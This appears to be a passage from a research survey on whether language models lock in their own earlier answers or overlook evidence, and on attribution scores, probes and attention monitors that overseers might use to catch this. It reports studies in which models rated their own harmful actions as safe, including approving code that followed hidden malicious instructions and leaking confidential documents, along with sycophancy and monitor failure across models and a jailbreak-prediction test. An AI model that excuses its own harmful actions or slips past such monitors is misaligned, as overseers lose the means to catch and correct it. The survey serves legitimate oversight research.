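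Their interventions give stronger evidence. In 324 of 537 cases, the model gave its own earlier wrong answer at least as much probability as the correct one. Masking the earlier commitments in those cases shifted the balance towards the correct answer by an average of 0.86 in log-probability per token. In the other 213 cases, masking changed almost nothing. They also replaced every earlier reply with a bland acknowledgement of the same length, such as "Message received", and let the model write a new final answer. Accuracy rose from 65.9% to 80.6%, which closed about two thirds of the gap to its accuracy when all the pieces came in one message. The words in the earlier replies therefore caused much of the loss, and splitting the pieces across several turns probably caused some of the rest.

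### Planted and removed answers

Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, found a similar loss with video, where the model can recheck the evidence at every turn. They showed a model 24 frames from a video, asked a question such as which object the user was thinking of, and gave the clues one at a time. Across 18 models, average accuracy was 50.0% when a single prompt listed the clues and 39.3% when the clues came over several turns.

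For six of the models, they then edited the earlier replies and had the model answer the last turn again. They removed the replies or replaced them with ones that gave a wrong or a correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers:

| Model | Own replies | Replies removed | Wrong answer planted | Correct answer planted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 15.7 | 92.7 |
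| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 17.6 | 78.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 23.2 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 5.9 | 90.5 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 8.9 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 46.0 | 59.1 |

The difference between the last two columns indicates how closely a model follows an earlier answer planted in its own turn. It is 13 points for GPT-4.1 and 85 for LLaVA-Video-7B. Yet LLaVA gained the least, 2.4 points, when its own replies were removed. Planting an answer measures how far a model can be swayed by what it seems to have said, while removing its replies measures how much they hurt its performance. A model can score high on one measure and low on the other, perhaps because its own replies rarely commit to an answer or because it has trouble combining clues from separate messages.

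Suresh and colleagues also tested how much the final answer depended on the video. They greyed out the frames that showed the relevant events, greyed out an equal number of other frames in a separate run, and compared the accuracy. Across seven models, the difference averaged 15.0 points when the question and all the clues came in one prompt, 5.7 points when they came over several turns, and 13.7 points over several turns with the models' earlier replies removed. Lower accuracy doesn't fully explain the drop from 15.0 to 5.7 points, because over several turns the models kept about 70% of their single-prompt accuracy but only 38% of the difference.

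This is the clearest sign so far that a model's own text can displace evidence that is still available. But low sensitivity isn't always a fault, because if an early reply correctly describes the video, the model can use that description instead of the frames. Suresh and colleagues mention both possibilities. Removing the replies improved accuracy, which suggests they did more harm than good.

### Context pollution in ordinary conversations

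Both experiments were designed to make the model answer too early. In ordinary conversations, the model's earlier replies are often unnecessary. Huang and colleagues gave four models real conversations with different parts of the history missing, and had GPT-5 compare the new responses with responses to the full history. Replacing each assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping everything, and so did keeping only the most recent exchange. About 36% of the users' later messages could be answered without any history.

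Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality slightly in the main comparison, so some of the assistant's replies contained something useful. For example, one user asked for citations and then complained that the second one didn't work. A model can't identify that citation without the assistant's reply.

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, invented facts or stylistic habits that carry over from a model's earlier output into later turns. Using a language model as judge, they found it in 14% of 729 turns by GPT-5.2 and in 39% of the conversations. The most common type, intent override, is close to lock-in because the model keeps the content or style of an earlier reply even though the user has corrected it or asked for something else. Other types include reused code and repeated false facts, which count as lock-in only if something in the conversation should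 have prompted a correction.

When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 cases of the three most common types disappeared, so the length of the history is an unlikely cause. However, some of these cases might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with its original replies in place. An error can also hardly carry over from a reply that has been removed. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologized for the unrelated text as if it had written it.

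### Deference to one's own text

That apology raises the question of whether models treat text differently because it appears in their own turn. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes and emails. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the other versions, it appeared in the model's own turn, and the model rated it in that turn or its next one.

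Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but as 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

The effect was strongest when the model had actually written the text. On coding tasks, baseline ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 for separating patches that passed their tests from patches that failed. This fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own patch in the next turn and to 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. For patches from another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when they appeared in the rating model's turn. Telling a model that it had written a patch changed its rating little, usually by less than half a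 point out of 10.

The self share can't detect this bias. Moving a patch from the user's message to the assistant's turn shifts the patch's whole score from the context to the prior output, even if the model's rating of the patch stays the same. The self share would therefore rise as much for an unbiased model as for a biased one.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, kept the text in the same place and changed only its stated source. They used 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale. After finding each model's preferred answer, they presented a different answer as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. The table shows how often, in percent, three of the eight models then gave the planted answer more probability than the one they had originally preferred:

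| Model | Attributed to the model itself | To the user | To another AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 44 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100 | 100 | 61 |

In the other five models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between the model itself and another AI was only 5 to 27 points. Wang and Koch conclude that the effect is weaker in newer models. They may well be right, but their groups don't follow age exactly, since the older group includes DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, and the newer one includes Phi-4, from late 2024. They also acknowledge that the newer models in their sample tend to be more capable, so age may not be the reason.

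The wording did matter here, since removing "your" from "Note that your previous answer was" made models adopt the planted answer less often. Removing "Note that" had no significant effect. This result may differ from Khullar and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A model can check a patch for errors regardless of who wrote it, but a moral dilemma has no correct answer to check against, so models may give more weight to consistency with an earlier judgement.

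Wang and Koch then presented an argument for the model's original preference. Seven of the models kept between 26% and 47% of their adopted answers, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. GPT-4o kept about 24%, whether the answer was attributed to itself, the user or another AI. So attribution strongly affected whether GPT-4o adopted a position but not whether it kept that position after a counterargument. This is good evidence that a model's deference to its own text is separate from lock-in, at least for moral questions. However, the test was a single exchange that restated the planted answer. A model might be less likely to abandon a position after arguing for it over several turns.

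### When a high self share is a warning

An assistant is often right to use its earlier work. Suppose the tenant mentions that the landlord's notice is dated 3 March. The assistant applies the 60 days in the lease and works out that the tenancy ends on 2 May. A few turns later, the tenant asks when to book a removal van. The answer should rest on the earlier calculation, so we would expect a high self share. If the tenant then corrects the date to 13 March and the assistant still answers 2 May instead of 12 May, its reasoning is locked in, but the self share could be about the same as before the correction.

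Lin and colleagues built a test in which the model has to use its own output. The assistant makes up a random number during the conversation, and at the end the user asks for the answer to the maths problem plus that number, which appears nowhere else. Their trained model got 82.5% right, the same as on the original problems. So training a model to rely less on its early guesses doesn't have to stop it from using earlier output it needs. However, they report this test only for the trained model, and remembering one number is much easier than deciding which parts of a long conversation are still valid.

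A self share is more informative if it is broken down by when the model wrote each piece of text. The assistant wrote its first "30 days" before the tenant pasted the lease, so tracing that reply back to its sources can't lead to the lease. A summary that the assistant wrote after reading the lease can draw on it. If the answer 30 has a high share on the old reply and a low share on the lease, an overseer has a reason to investigate. The total self share would hide this, because it combines the old reply with the summary and the opening words of the current answer.

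Even this narrower share can mislead. If the scores don't keep their signs, an assistant that corrects itself could look like one that repeats itself. The new text also has to be relevant, because if the tenant had pasted only the parking rules, the assistant would have been right to stay with 30. And the default from training may be enough to produce 30 by itself. The old reply can then get a high score, especially from attention, without affecting the answer.

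### Replacing the earlier answer

Replacing the old reply deals with the last of these problems. The overseer leaves the lease and the tenant's messages as they are, changes only the number in the assistant's first reply, and has the assistant write a whole new answer. The table shows what three assistants would most likely answer:

| Assistant's first reply | Locked in | Falls back on a default | Follows the lease |
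| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "30 days" (original) | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| "20 days" | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| "Thanks, I'll look into it." | 60 | 30 | 60 |

In the original conversation, the first two assistants look the same. They differ in the other two rows, because the locked-in assistant follows whatever number is in its first reply, while the other answers 30 regardless. Kumaran's group used the same idea when they hid a model's first choice of latitude.

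So replacement is the better test of lock-in, but an overseer still has to judge whether the assistant should have changed its answer. Replacement shows that the answer depends on the earlier reply, which is a fault only if later evidence should have overridden that reply. It is not a fault in Lin and colleagues' memory test, where a good model's final answer would change if the overseer changed the random number. The lease example is easy to judge because the lease is explicit and arrived after the first reply.

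The measured effect also depends on the replacement. Results from Khullar and colleagues suggest that a planted number may have less influence than one the assistant wrote itself, so a small effect doesn't rule out lock-in. When Suresh and colleagues replaced every earlier reply with the neutral text "Noted.", four of the six models improved, but Kimi-VL-A3B fell from 20.8% to 7.9% because it answered "Noted." to most of the final questions. It would be sensible to try several replacements, including different numbers and neutral sentences.

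Testing every reply in a long conversation this way would take a lot of compute. Only a few replies usually matter, so attribution could help by suggesting which ones to replace first. The scores would only have to rank the important replies near the top, which is a much weaker requirement than showing that an answer is locked in.

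## Whether the split can reveal ignored evidence

The hypothesis predicts that ignored evidence leaves a low share on the lease. But a low share can have at least four causes, and only one of them is clearly a failure. Suppose an overseer finds a share of 5% on the lease in four different conversations:

| Cause | What happened | Answer | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlooked | The notice clause is on page 12, and the assistant missed it | 30 | yes |
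| Rejected | The lease is an unsigned draft, and the assistant noticed | 30 | no |
| Already known | The flat is in Delaware, where the rule is 60 days anyway | 60 | perhaps |
| Absorbed | The assistant summarized the lease two turns ago and now uses the summary | 60 | no |

The self share doesn't separate them either. It could be high in the first conversation because of the old reply of 30, and in the last because of the summary. Tracing the summary back to the lease would deal with the last case, which is provenance collapse. Signed scores might help with the rejected draft, since it may have a negative score for the answer of 30, which a method that drops negative scores would hide. But a valid lease that the assistant read and underweighted could also have a negative score.

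Models sometimes overlook evidence in long texts. In a controlled test with three open models, *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found that all three answered much better from short extracts than from the same evidence inside a long context. But on questions derived from HotpotQA, which require facts from several passages, the models did better with the full text, perhaps because the extracts left out information they needed.

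A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model overlooked anything. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested models on questions about long documents. Even when the retrieved pages included every page they needed, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro scored 25.9 and 19.9 points lower than when they got only the right pages. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 2 to 4 points. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) reports 2,758 answers that didn't exactly match the expected answer, 1,510 of them after the model had read every necessary paragraph. Some of those were probably correct answers in different words. An assistant that takes 30 from the deposit clause has also taken the wrong value from a source it read, and its share on the lease could be high.

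### Hallucinated translations

Machine translation should be an easier case, because a translation always has to depend on its source. Voita and colleagues had linked hallucinations to a low source share, but they tested this with unrelated prefixes instead of hallucinations that a model wrote itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, tested that hypothesis and two others on a model's own output:

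| Hypothesis | Prediction for hallucinations | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low source contribution | The source as a whole contributes less | Did not hold |
| Local source contribution | A few source tokens contribute most of the total | Held |
| Static source contribution | The same source tokens contribute at every step | Held |

They took English sentences that their model translated well into Chinese, then misspelled words, capitalized them or inserted a random token. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it had almost nothing in common with the old one. This gave 2,200 pairs of sound and hallucinated translations, which they compared using Voita's version of relevance propagation. The source share was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1.

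The clearest difference was in how the contributions moved. In a sound translation, different source words matter as the model works through the sentence. In a hallucination, the contributions stay on much the same words, often near the beginning. To measure this, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues divided each translation into $M$ segments of $k$ tokens, averaged the source contributions within each segment to get a vector $\bar{\mathbf R}_m$, and compared neighbouring segments:

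$$s_k=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M-1}\cos\big(\bar{\mathbf R}_m,\bar{\mathbf R}_{m+1}\big)$$

A value near 1 means that the pattern hardly changes. A small classifier, trained only on the artificial hallucinations, used this measure and the contributions of the first and last source tokens. On natural hallucinations that people had labelled, its AUROC was 91.4 for German to English and 96.5 for English to Chinese. Without this measure, the scores fell to 76.6 and 80.0.

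A low source share can still be informative. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used ALTI+ on 3,415 labelled translations, 323 of them natural hallucinations. For detecting translations with no connection to the source, a low source share had an AUROC of 98.7, compared with 93.5 for the model's own probability of the translation. For all hallucinations, including partial ones, the AUROCs were 84.9 and 83.0. The two studies used different attribution methods and different kinds of hallucination, so it is hard to say why the source share worked in only one.

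The partial hallucinations are closer to the lease problem. If the assistant summarizes the lease correctly except for the number, one wrong token will hardly change an average over the whole reply. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging may explain the weaker result.

Lu and colleagues average their seven terms separately for each part of speech, because a low document share is normal for "the" but suspicious for a noun. A classifier trained on these averages detected unsupported answers with an AUROC of 79 to 91 on five models. But the warning signs differed between models. When the final rescaling step contributed heavily to numerals, this pointed to hallucination in Llama-2-7B but to a sound answer in Llama-2-13B. The method also assumes that the document is relevant and correct, so it doesn't apply to the unsigned draft.

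### When the model already knows the answer

In the Delaware conversation, deleting the lease might lower the probability of 60 only from 0.96 to 0.95. Leave-one-out would then give the lease a score of $\log(0.96/0.95)=0.01$, about the same as the parking rules would get. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* examines this problem with four attribution methods, including ContextCite and TokenShapley.

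To control what the models knew, the researchers trained three open models further on cybersecurity documents. They wrote a context for each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, combining three passages from those documents with three from documents outside the training set. An attribution method unaffected by what the model knows would rank the passages the same way before and after training. The methods scored between 0.34 and 0.56 on a measure of overlap where 1 means identical rankings.

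The study treats this instability as a fault, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after training. That is reasonable for a tool meant to find supporting passages, but if the tool is meant to measure how much a passage contributed to the answer, a lower score may be correct, since the model can now answer without the passage.

The researchers also used the scores to guess which passages came from the training documents. They kept only questions that a model could answer without any context after training but not before. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An overseer therefore can't tell from a low score whether the model already knew the content. But the result doesn't show that the scores are wrong about what caused an answer, because the labels record only where a passage came from, and a model can still read a passage it has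 seen before.

The standard tests of attribution can't detect this problem, because they also work by removing text. If deleting the lease changes almost nothing, a score of 0.01 predicts that effect almost perfectly, so the linear datamodeling score is high. The top-k log-probability drop is little help, because removing the lease has much the same effect as removing the parking rules. ContextCite had a linear datamodeling score of 0.97 with Llama-3-8B on one set of questions, yet it was close to chance at identifying the training passages.

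The study therefore proposes two measures based on correct answers. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy with all the passages, none of them, only the top-ranked ones, or all except those:

$$\text{utility}=\frac{A_{\text{top only}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{none}}},\qquad \text{removal impact}=\frac{A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{without top}}}{A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{none}}}$$

With Qwen3-32B, the three passages that a method called TracLLM ranked highest recovered the whole benefit of the context, but removing them lost only 44% of it. The other passages must have contained much of the same information. The researchers calculate both measures on the model before the extra training, because afterward the benefit of the context, which is the denominator, might be close to zero. An overseer who suspects that an assistant already knows Delaware law can't do this, because they have no version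 of the assistant without that knowledge.

Attention may be more useful here. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) studied models that choose from a list of answers without first writing any text. It trained a method to predict leave-one-out scores from attention, much as AT2 does, and tested whether the method's top-ranked passage was one that people had marked as evidence. The method did better than leave-one-out on 20 of 24 models. The two were about equal on questions where removing one passage could change the prediction substantially, and the attention-based method did better on the rest, which included cases where the evidence appeared twice or the model could answer without it. So attention scores may identify the notice clause even when deleting it has no effect. That would be some evidence that the model didn't overlook the clause, but people marked those passages because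 they support the answer, so the test doesn't show that the model used them.

### The AttriWiki probe

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* tries to read the source of an answer from the model's internal state. It trains a probe, a small classifier, on AttriWiki, a dataset built so that each answer has only one possible source. For each Wikipedia passage, the researchers chose a name and asked the model for it in three ways without showing the passage:

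- If the model produced the name at least once, they removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall it.
- If the model never produced the name, they left it in the passage, so the model had to read it there.

Each passage ended with a cue such as "The river is called". This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probe combines the hidden states $\mathbf h_\ell$ from all layers, using learned weights $\alpha_\ell$ that sum to one, and converts the result into a probability that the answer came from memory:

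$$P(\text{memory})=\sigma\Big(\mathbf w^\top\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell\mathbf h_\ell+b\Big)$$

The probe's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two sources, was 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name and 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer. Classifiers given only the passage's text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording partly predicted the source, but much less accurately than the probe did.

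Without further training, the probe was 92% to nearly 100% accurate on SQuAD, where the answers came from a passage, and 96% to nearly 100% accurate on WebQuestions, where there was no passage. But a classifier that only checked for a passage would score 100% on both. A better test paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory. When the context contradicted what the model had learned, as a lease that says 60 contradicts an assistant's default of 30, macro-F1 was between 0.77 and 0.81.

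When both sources could supply the answer, as in the Delaware example, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the context. The researchers conclude that models prefer the context in such cases. They may be right, but the probe's attributions couldn't be checked because nobody knows the true source of these answers.

The probe's labels were also related to mistakes. When the question required the model's memory but the probe indicated that the model had relied on an irrelevant passage, errors were up to about 70% more likely. When the answer was in the passage but the probe pointed to memory, they were about 30% more likely. Many answers were still wrong when the model used the right source. Suppose a lease requires 60 days from the landlord and 30 from the tenant, and the assistant gives the tenant's figure when asked for the landlord's. The probe could correctly indicate that the answer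 came from the context, but the overseer would still have a wrong answer.

An overseer would also need to train a new probe for each model. The researchers deliberately left numbers and dates out of the training data, so it is unclear how well the probe would handle "60". The probe has no category for prior output, so the summarized lease has no obvious label.

### Changing the decisive fact

The replacement test that Abbas and colleagues used is a more precise measure of evidence responsiveness, because it changes the decisive fact throughout the document and checks whether the answer changes to match. *FIDES* (2026) explains that keeping the rest of the passage fixed separates a failure to follow evidence from a failure to find it in a search. The test is also easy to run on a large scale. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) produced 99,094 examples by automatically replacing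 the name that answers each question.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, ran a more careful version on questions about scientific papers. They changed one decisive fact and every statement that depended on it, then checked that the edited paper supported only the new answer. They measured how often a model gave the new answer, and also its bypass rate, which is how often it kept the old one. With $D$ as the original paper, $D'$ as the edited one, and $a$ as the original answer:

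$$\text{bypass}=P\big(\text{answer}(D')=a\;\big|\;\text{answer}(D)=a\big)$$

They used the test to study distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-4B before and after this training:

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0 | 52.4 |
| Correct when the decisive passage is paraphrased | 48.7 | 51.9 |
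| Correct on the edited paper | 44.5 | 39.2 |
| Keeps the old answer (bypass) | 20.1 | 35.8 |
| Declines to answer when the evidence is missing | 22.0 | 14.4 |

An ordinary accuracy test would have shown only an improvement. Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen when each question comes with only one document, because a model that has memorized an answer to every question then behaves exactly like one that reads the documents. If a question comes with two documents that support different answers, the memorizing model can be right for at most one document.

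The rise in bypass was largest where the untrained model already favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. Bypass rose from 29% to 49% among the quarter of questions with the strongest preference, compared with a rise from 12% to 17% among the quarter with the weakest. This suggests that the model used knowledge from training in place of some of the evidence, although the researchers don't claim to have identified the mechanism.

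Bypass and accuracy are both worth reporting, because one can improve without the other. When the researchers added edited papers to the training, the model repeated the old answer less often (bypass fell from 35.8% to 27.2%) but got no better at finding the new one (accuracy on edited papers fell from 39.2% to 38.5%).

### What the changed-fact test misses

In the lease example, the test separates some of the causes but not all. The table adds a second test, in which the assistant sees only a one-page excerpt with the heading and the changed clause. It shows the answers an overseer could expect:

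| Cause of the low share | Original lease | 60 changed to 45 | Short excerpt with 45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlooked | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Rejected as an unsigned draft | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Already known, and the assistant checks the lease | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Already known, and the assistant doesn't check | 60 | 60 | 45 or 60 |
| Absorbed into a summary | 60 | 45 | 45 |

For the last row, the assistant must write its summary again from the changed lease. If the overseer keeps the old summary, the conversation contains both 45 and 60, and an answer of 60 may come from that summary.

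Changing the lease can't by itself show whether the assistant overlooked the change or rejected it, because the answer stays at 30 in both cases. The excerpt helps, but an assistant with a strong default might also answer 30 there. If the assistant gives a reason, such as the draft being unsigned, the overseer can test it by adding a signature and asking again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports a similar test on six open models that had to choose between candidates. When a model said it rejected a candidate because the profile lacked some fact, inserting that fact moved the choice more than inserting an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57), so the stated reasons had some connection to the choices. However, the probability of a single forced token moved in the opposite direction from the written answers, which Rastogi could not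 explain. For this test, it seems safer to let the assistant write a whole reply.

The test also doesn't show where the original answer came from. If a Delaware assistant changes its answer from 60 to 45 to match a new number in the lease, the lease can override what the assistant learned in training. But the assistant may still have relied on its training when the lease agreed with it, and given the lease more weight only because the new number was unexpected.

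Finally, the test rewards a model for following the document even when it shouldn't. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), a model that answered 92.8% of questions correctly from memory got 36.0% right when given misleading passages. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models reports of medical trials and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the reports, with things like bowling balls or mustard gas. The models mostly accepted the results. Even when the prompt told them to be sceptical, each model's share of answers marked "uncertain" rose by an average of less than 13 percentage points.

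A model that accepts anything in its context would do very well on the changed-fact test. The overseer therefore also needs documents that the assistant should reject, such as a lease that sets 5 days in a state where the law requires 30.

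## How well the signals hold up as oversight tools

An overseer can easily change a clause in one lease and run the assistant again. With thousands of conversations a day, they need a cheaper signal to pick out the few that deserve such a test. Attribution scores, attention ratios and probes of a model's internal state are all candidates, and researchers can validate them at four levels:

| Level | What a test has to show | In the lease example |
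| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | The score reflects what the model computed | Deleting the lease changes the answer about as much as its score predicts |
| Prediction | The score separates labelled failures from sound answers | The tenant's claim scores higher when the assistant gives in than when it doesn't |
| Transfer | The score still does so on new models and tasks | An alarm built for leases and one assistant also works for medical notes and another assistant |
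| Decision | Overseers decide better with the score than without it | A reviewer catches more wrong notice periods, or rejects fewer right ones |

A signal can pass one level and fail another. On some questions, ContextCite predicted the effects of removing text very well but barely distinguished passages that were in the model's training data from those that were not. A detector can also predict failures without reflecting the computation behind an answer, for instance if it uses attention from a different model. Researchers have used removal tests to check most attribution methods at the computation level, and many studies have tested prediction. Fewer have tested transfer, and their results conflict.

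### Retests of the lookback ratio

Chuang and colleagues trained the Lookback Lens on one task and tested it on another, and in eight-token windows its AUROC was 66 in both directions. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, retrained it on Llama-2-7B with its original training script but their own prompt and datasets. They compared it with AggTruth Sum, which adds up each head's attention to the supplied document and leaves out the system prompt and the user's question. GPT-4o again supplied the labels. The table gives AUROC scores:

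| Trained on | Tested on | Lookback Lens | AggTruth Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions (Natural Questions) | Questions (HotpotQA) | 75.2 | 72.3 |
| Questions | Summaries (XSum) | 64.3 | 67.0 |
| Questions | Summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| Summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | Summaries (XSum) | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| Summaries | Questions (HotpotQA) | 52.3 | 72.4 |
| Summaries | Questions (Natural Questions) | 52.1 | 66.0 |

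The Lookback Lens worked about as well as Chuang and colleagues had reported when it was trained on question answering and tested on summaries, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when it was trained on summaries and tested on question answering. Matys and colleagues suspect that it is less robust because it counts attention to the whole prompt, which changes with the task.

AggTruth's lead after training on questions is less certain. The table shows its results with the best of several rules for selecting heads, and the researchers judged those rules by their scores on these same test sets. With all heads, its score on XSum drops from 67.0 to 58.2, below the Lookback Lens. After training on summaries, AggTruth still leads with all heads, scoring 72.2 and 66.0 on the two sets of questions.

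Ogasa and Arase (2025) got much worse results for the Lookback Lens in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*. They used RAGTruth, about 18,000 model responses with the unsupported spans marked, and scored detectors by F1 on single tokens. F1 combines precision, the fraction of flagged tokens that are unsupported, with recall, the fraction of unsupported tokens that are flagged. With eight-token windows and attention from Llama-3-8B, the Lookback Lens scored 20.5 on questions, 0.6 on descriptions written from structured data, and zero on summaries. The best versions of their own detector scored between 44.5 and 56.3 on the three tasks.

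On answers to questions, the Lookback Lens had a precision of 54% and a recall of 13%, so about half the tokens it flagged were unsupported, but it missed most of the unsupported tokens. Ogasa and Arase explain that it had overfitted to the majority class, supported tokens. Only about 5% of the tokens in the answers and 3% in the summaries were unsupported. If a classifier gives supported tokens an average probability of 2% of being unsupported, and unsupported tokens an average of 10%, it may rank them well enough to have a good AUROC. But with a cutoff of 50% it will flag almost nothing, so its F1 will be close to zero.

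The choice of measure therefore probably explains much of the disagreement, but perhaps not all of it. Ogasa and Arase also added the lookback ratios to their own features and saw no improvement, which suggests that the ratios held little extra information. The contexts were longer, averaging 723 tokens for summaries and 400 for questions, and the averaged ratio depends on length. The attention also came from a model that hadn't written the text.

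Their own detector uses only attention within the response, such as how much attention each token receives from later tokens. It did better without using attention to the context, which casts some doubt on the idea that the balance between context and prior output reveals unsupported claims. A practical drawback is that the detector can't evaluate a token until the model has written the rest of the response.

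### Moving a monitor to a new model

The Lookback Lens learns a coefficient for each head, so it relies on each head behaving the same way wherever the detector is used. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) checked this with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. It compared the lookback ratios of heads at the same position in the two models, for the same hallucinated token, and found a correlation of 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30, for instance, had a ratio close to the maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral.

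There is a simple reason for this. An attention layer adds up the results of its $H$ heads:

$$\text{output}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(h)}V^{(h)}W^{(h)}$$

$A^{(h)}$ contains the attention weights of head $h$, $V^{(h)}$ its value vectors, and $W^{(h)}$ the weights that convert its result into the layer's output. The heads' contributions are summed, so renumbering the heads doesn't change the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect head 13 to have the same function in two separately trained models.

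LEMON is a monitor whose output doesn't depend on this numbering either. It treats tokens as points in a graph and links each token to all earlier ones. Each link includes the attention weights of every head, and each point includes the probability that the model gave the token. A small neural network passes information along the links and treats all heads in a layer alike. It also treats shifts in layer numbering as harmless, which is only approximately true because layers run in a fixed order. LEMON produces a score after every token.

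Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, and repeated this until each of the six had been the test model. The AUROC scores are averages over the six models and the three RAGTruth tasks:

| Detector | AUROC on unseen models |
| --- | --- |
| Lookback ratio | 51.5 |
| Lookback ratio, heads matched between models first | 57.1 |
| Probe of internal states | 51.4 |
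| Token probabilities | 59.8 |
| LEMON | 69.4 |

Neither the unmatched lookback ratio nor the internal-state probe did much better than guessing. Chuang and colleagues' transfer between two Llama models worked better, but it relied on marked spans and a fitted map between the heads.

Attention accounts for only part of LEMON's advantage. A version of the network that received token probabilities but no attention scored 64.5, and one that received attention but no probabilities scored 65.6. Adding attention to the probabilities, which don't separate context from prior output, raised the score by about five points.

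The largest gain, almost 14 points, came from ten further models on two new datasets, where LEMON scored 67.7 and token probabilities 53.8. These models answered factual questions from memory. LEMON was trained on answers that were supposed to follow a document, yet it worked about as well without one. It therefore seems to detect signs of error in general, so the tenant's overseer couldn't conclude from a high score that the assistant had neglected the lease.

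For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, the researchers used only the original six models. The monitor predicted from the prompt alone whether the attack would succeed. LEMON's better version scored 65.0, compared with 58.5 for a simple measure of attention to the instructions. Every attack used the same suffix, so the test doesn't show whether LEMON would work on other kinds of attack. Bar-Shalom and colleagues list sycophancy as a possible target for monitoring, but their experiments don't cover sycophancy or lock-in. The 16 models they used date from 2023 to 2025 and have at most 13 billion parameters.

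### Rival signals for sycophancy

The simplest signal for sycophancy is attention to the user's opinion. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, used it as a baseline. They took the attention from each token of the answer to each token that expresses the user's view, and averaged it over all such pairs and all layers. A small classifier combined this average with the maximum attention to the same tokens and the attention from the last token. Their own method, NeuroCogMap, groups a model's internal features into 270 clusters and compares their activity in sycophantic and independent answers. The table gives AUROC scores for factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, and for requests for feedback on work that the user claims to have written or to like:

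| Model | Task | Attention to the user's view | NeuroCogMap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B | factual questions | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | feedback | 58.2 | 64.6 |
| Gemma2-9B-IT | factual questions | 56.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma2-9B-IT | feedback | 64.9 | 69.6 |

Attention to the user's view is a weak signal, though better than guessing. It ranks the two tasks in opposite orders in the two models, so a threshold set on one model would probably not work on the other. The factual questions also share a weakness with the Authority Share Index experiment, because the user's suggestion is always wrong in both.

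Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MONICA*, look for sycophancy while the model is still reasoning. They collected responses to questions with a misleading cue and had a language model such as GPT-4o extract typical sycophantic and independent passages from the early, middle and late parts. From these they built 2,000 examples of each kind and trained a probe on every layer's internal state $h$:

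$$\text{drift score}=\sigma(\mathbf w^\top\mathbf h+b)$$

MONICA calculates this score at regular intervals as the model writes, always at the end of a sentence. When the score passes a threshold, MONICA steers the model's internal state more strongly away from sycophancy.

In Qwen3-4B, probes in the middle and later layers scored over 80% on a validation set. Hu and colleagues built that set the same way as the training data, using a procedure that favours sentences that openly defer to the user, such as "The user says C, so I will go with C." A reader could spot these without a probe. Cases like Claude's cosine calculation, which looked like ordinary arithmetic, are harder to detect.

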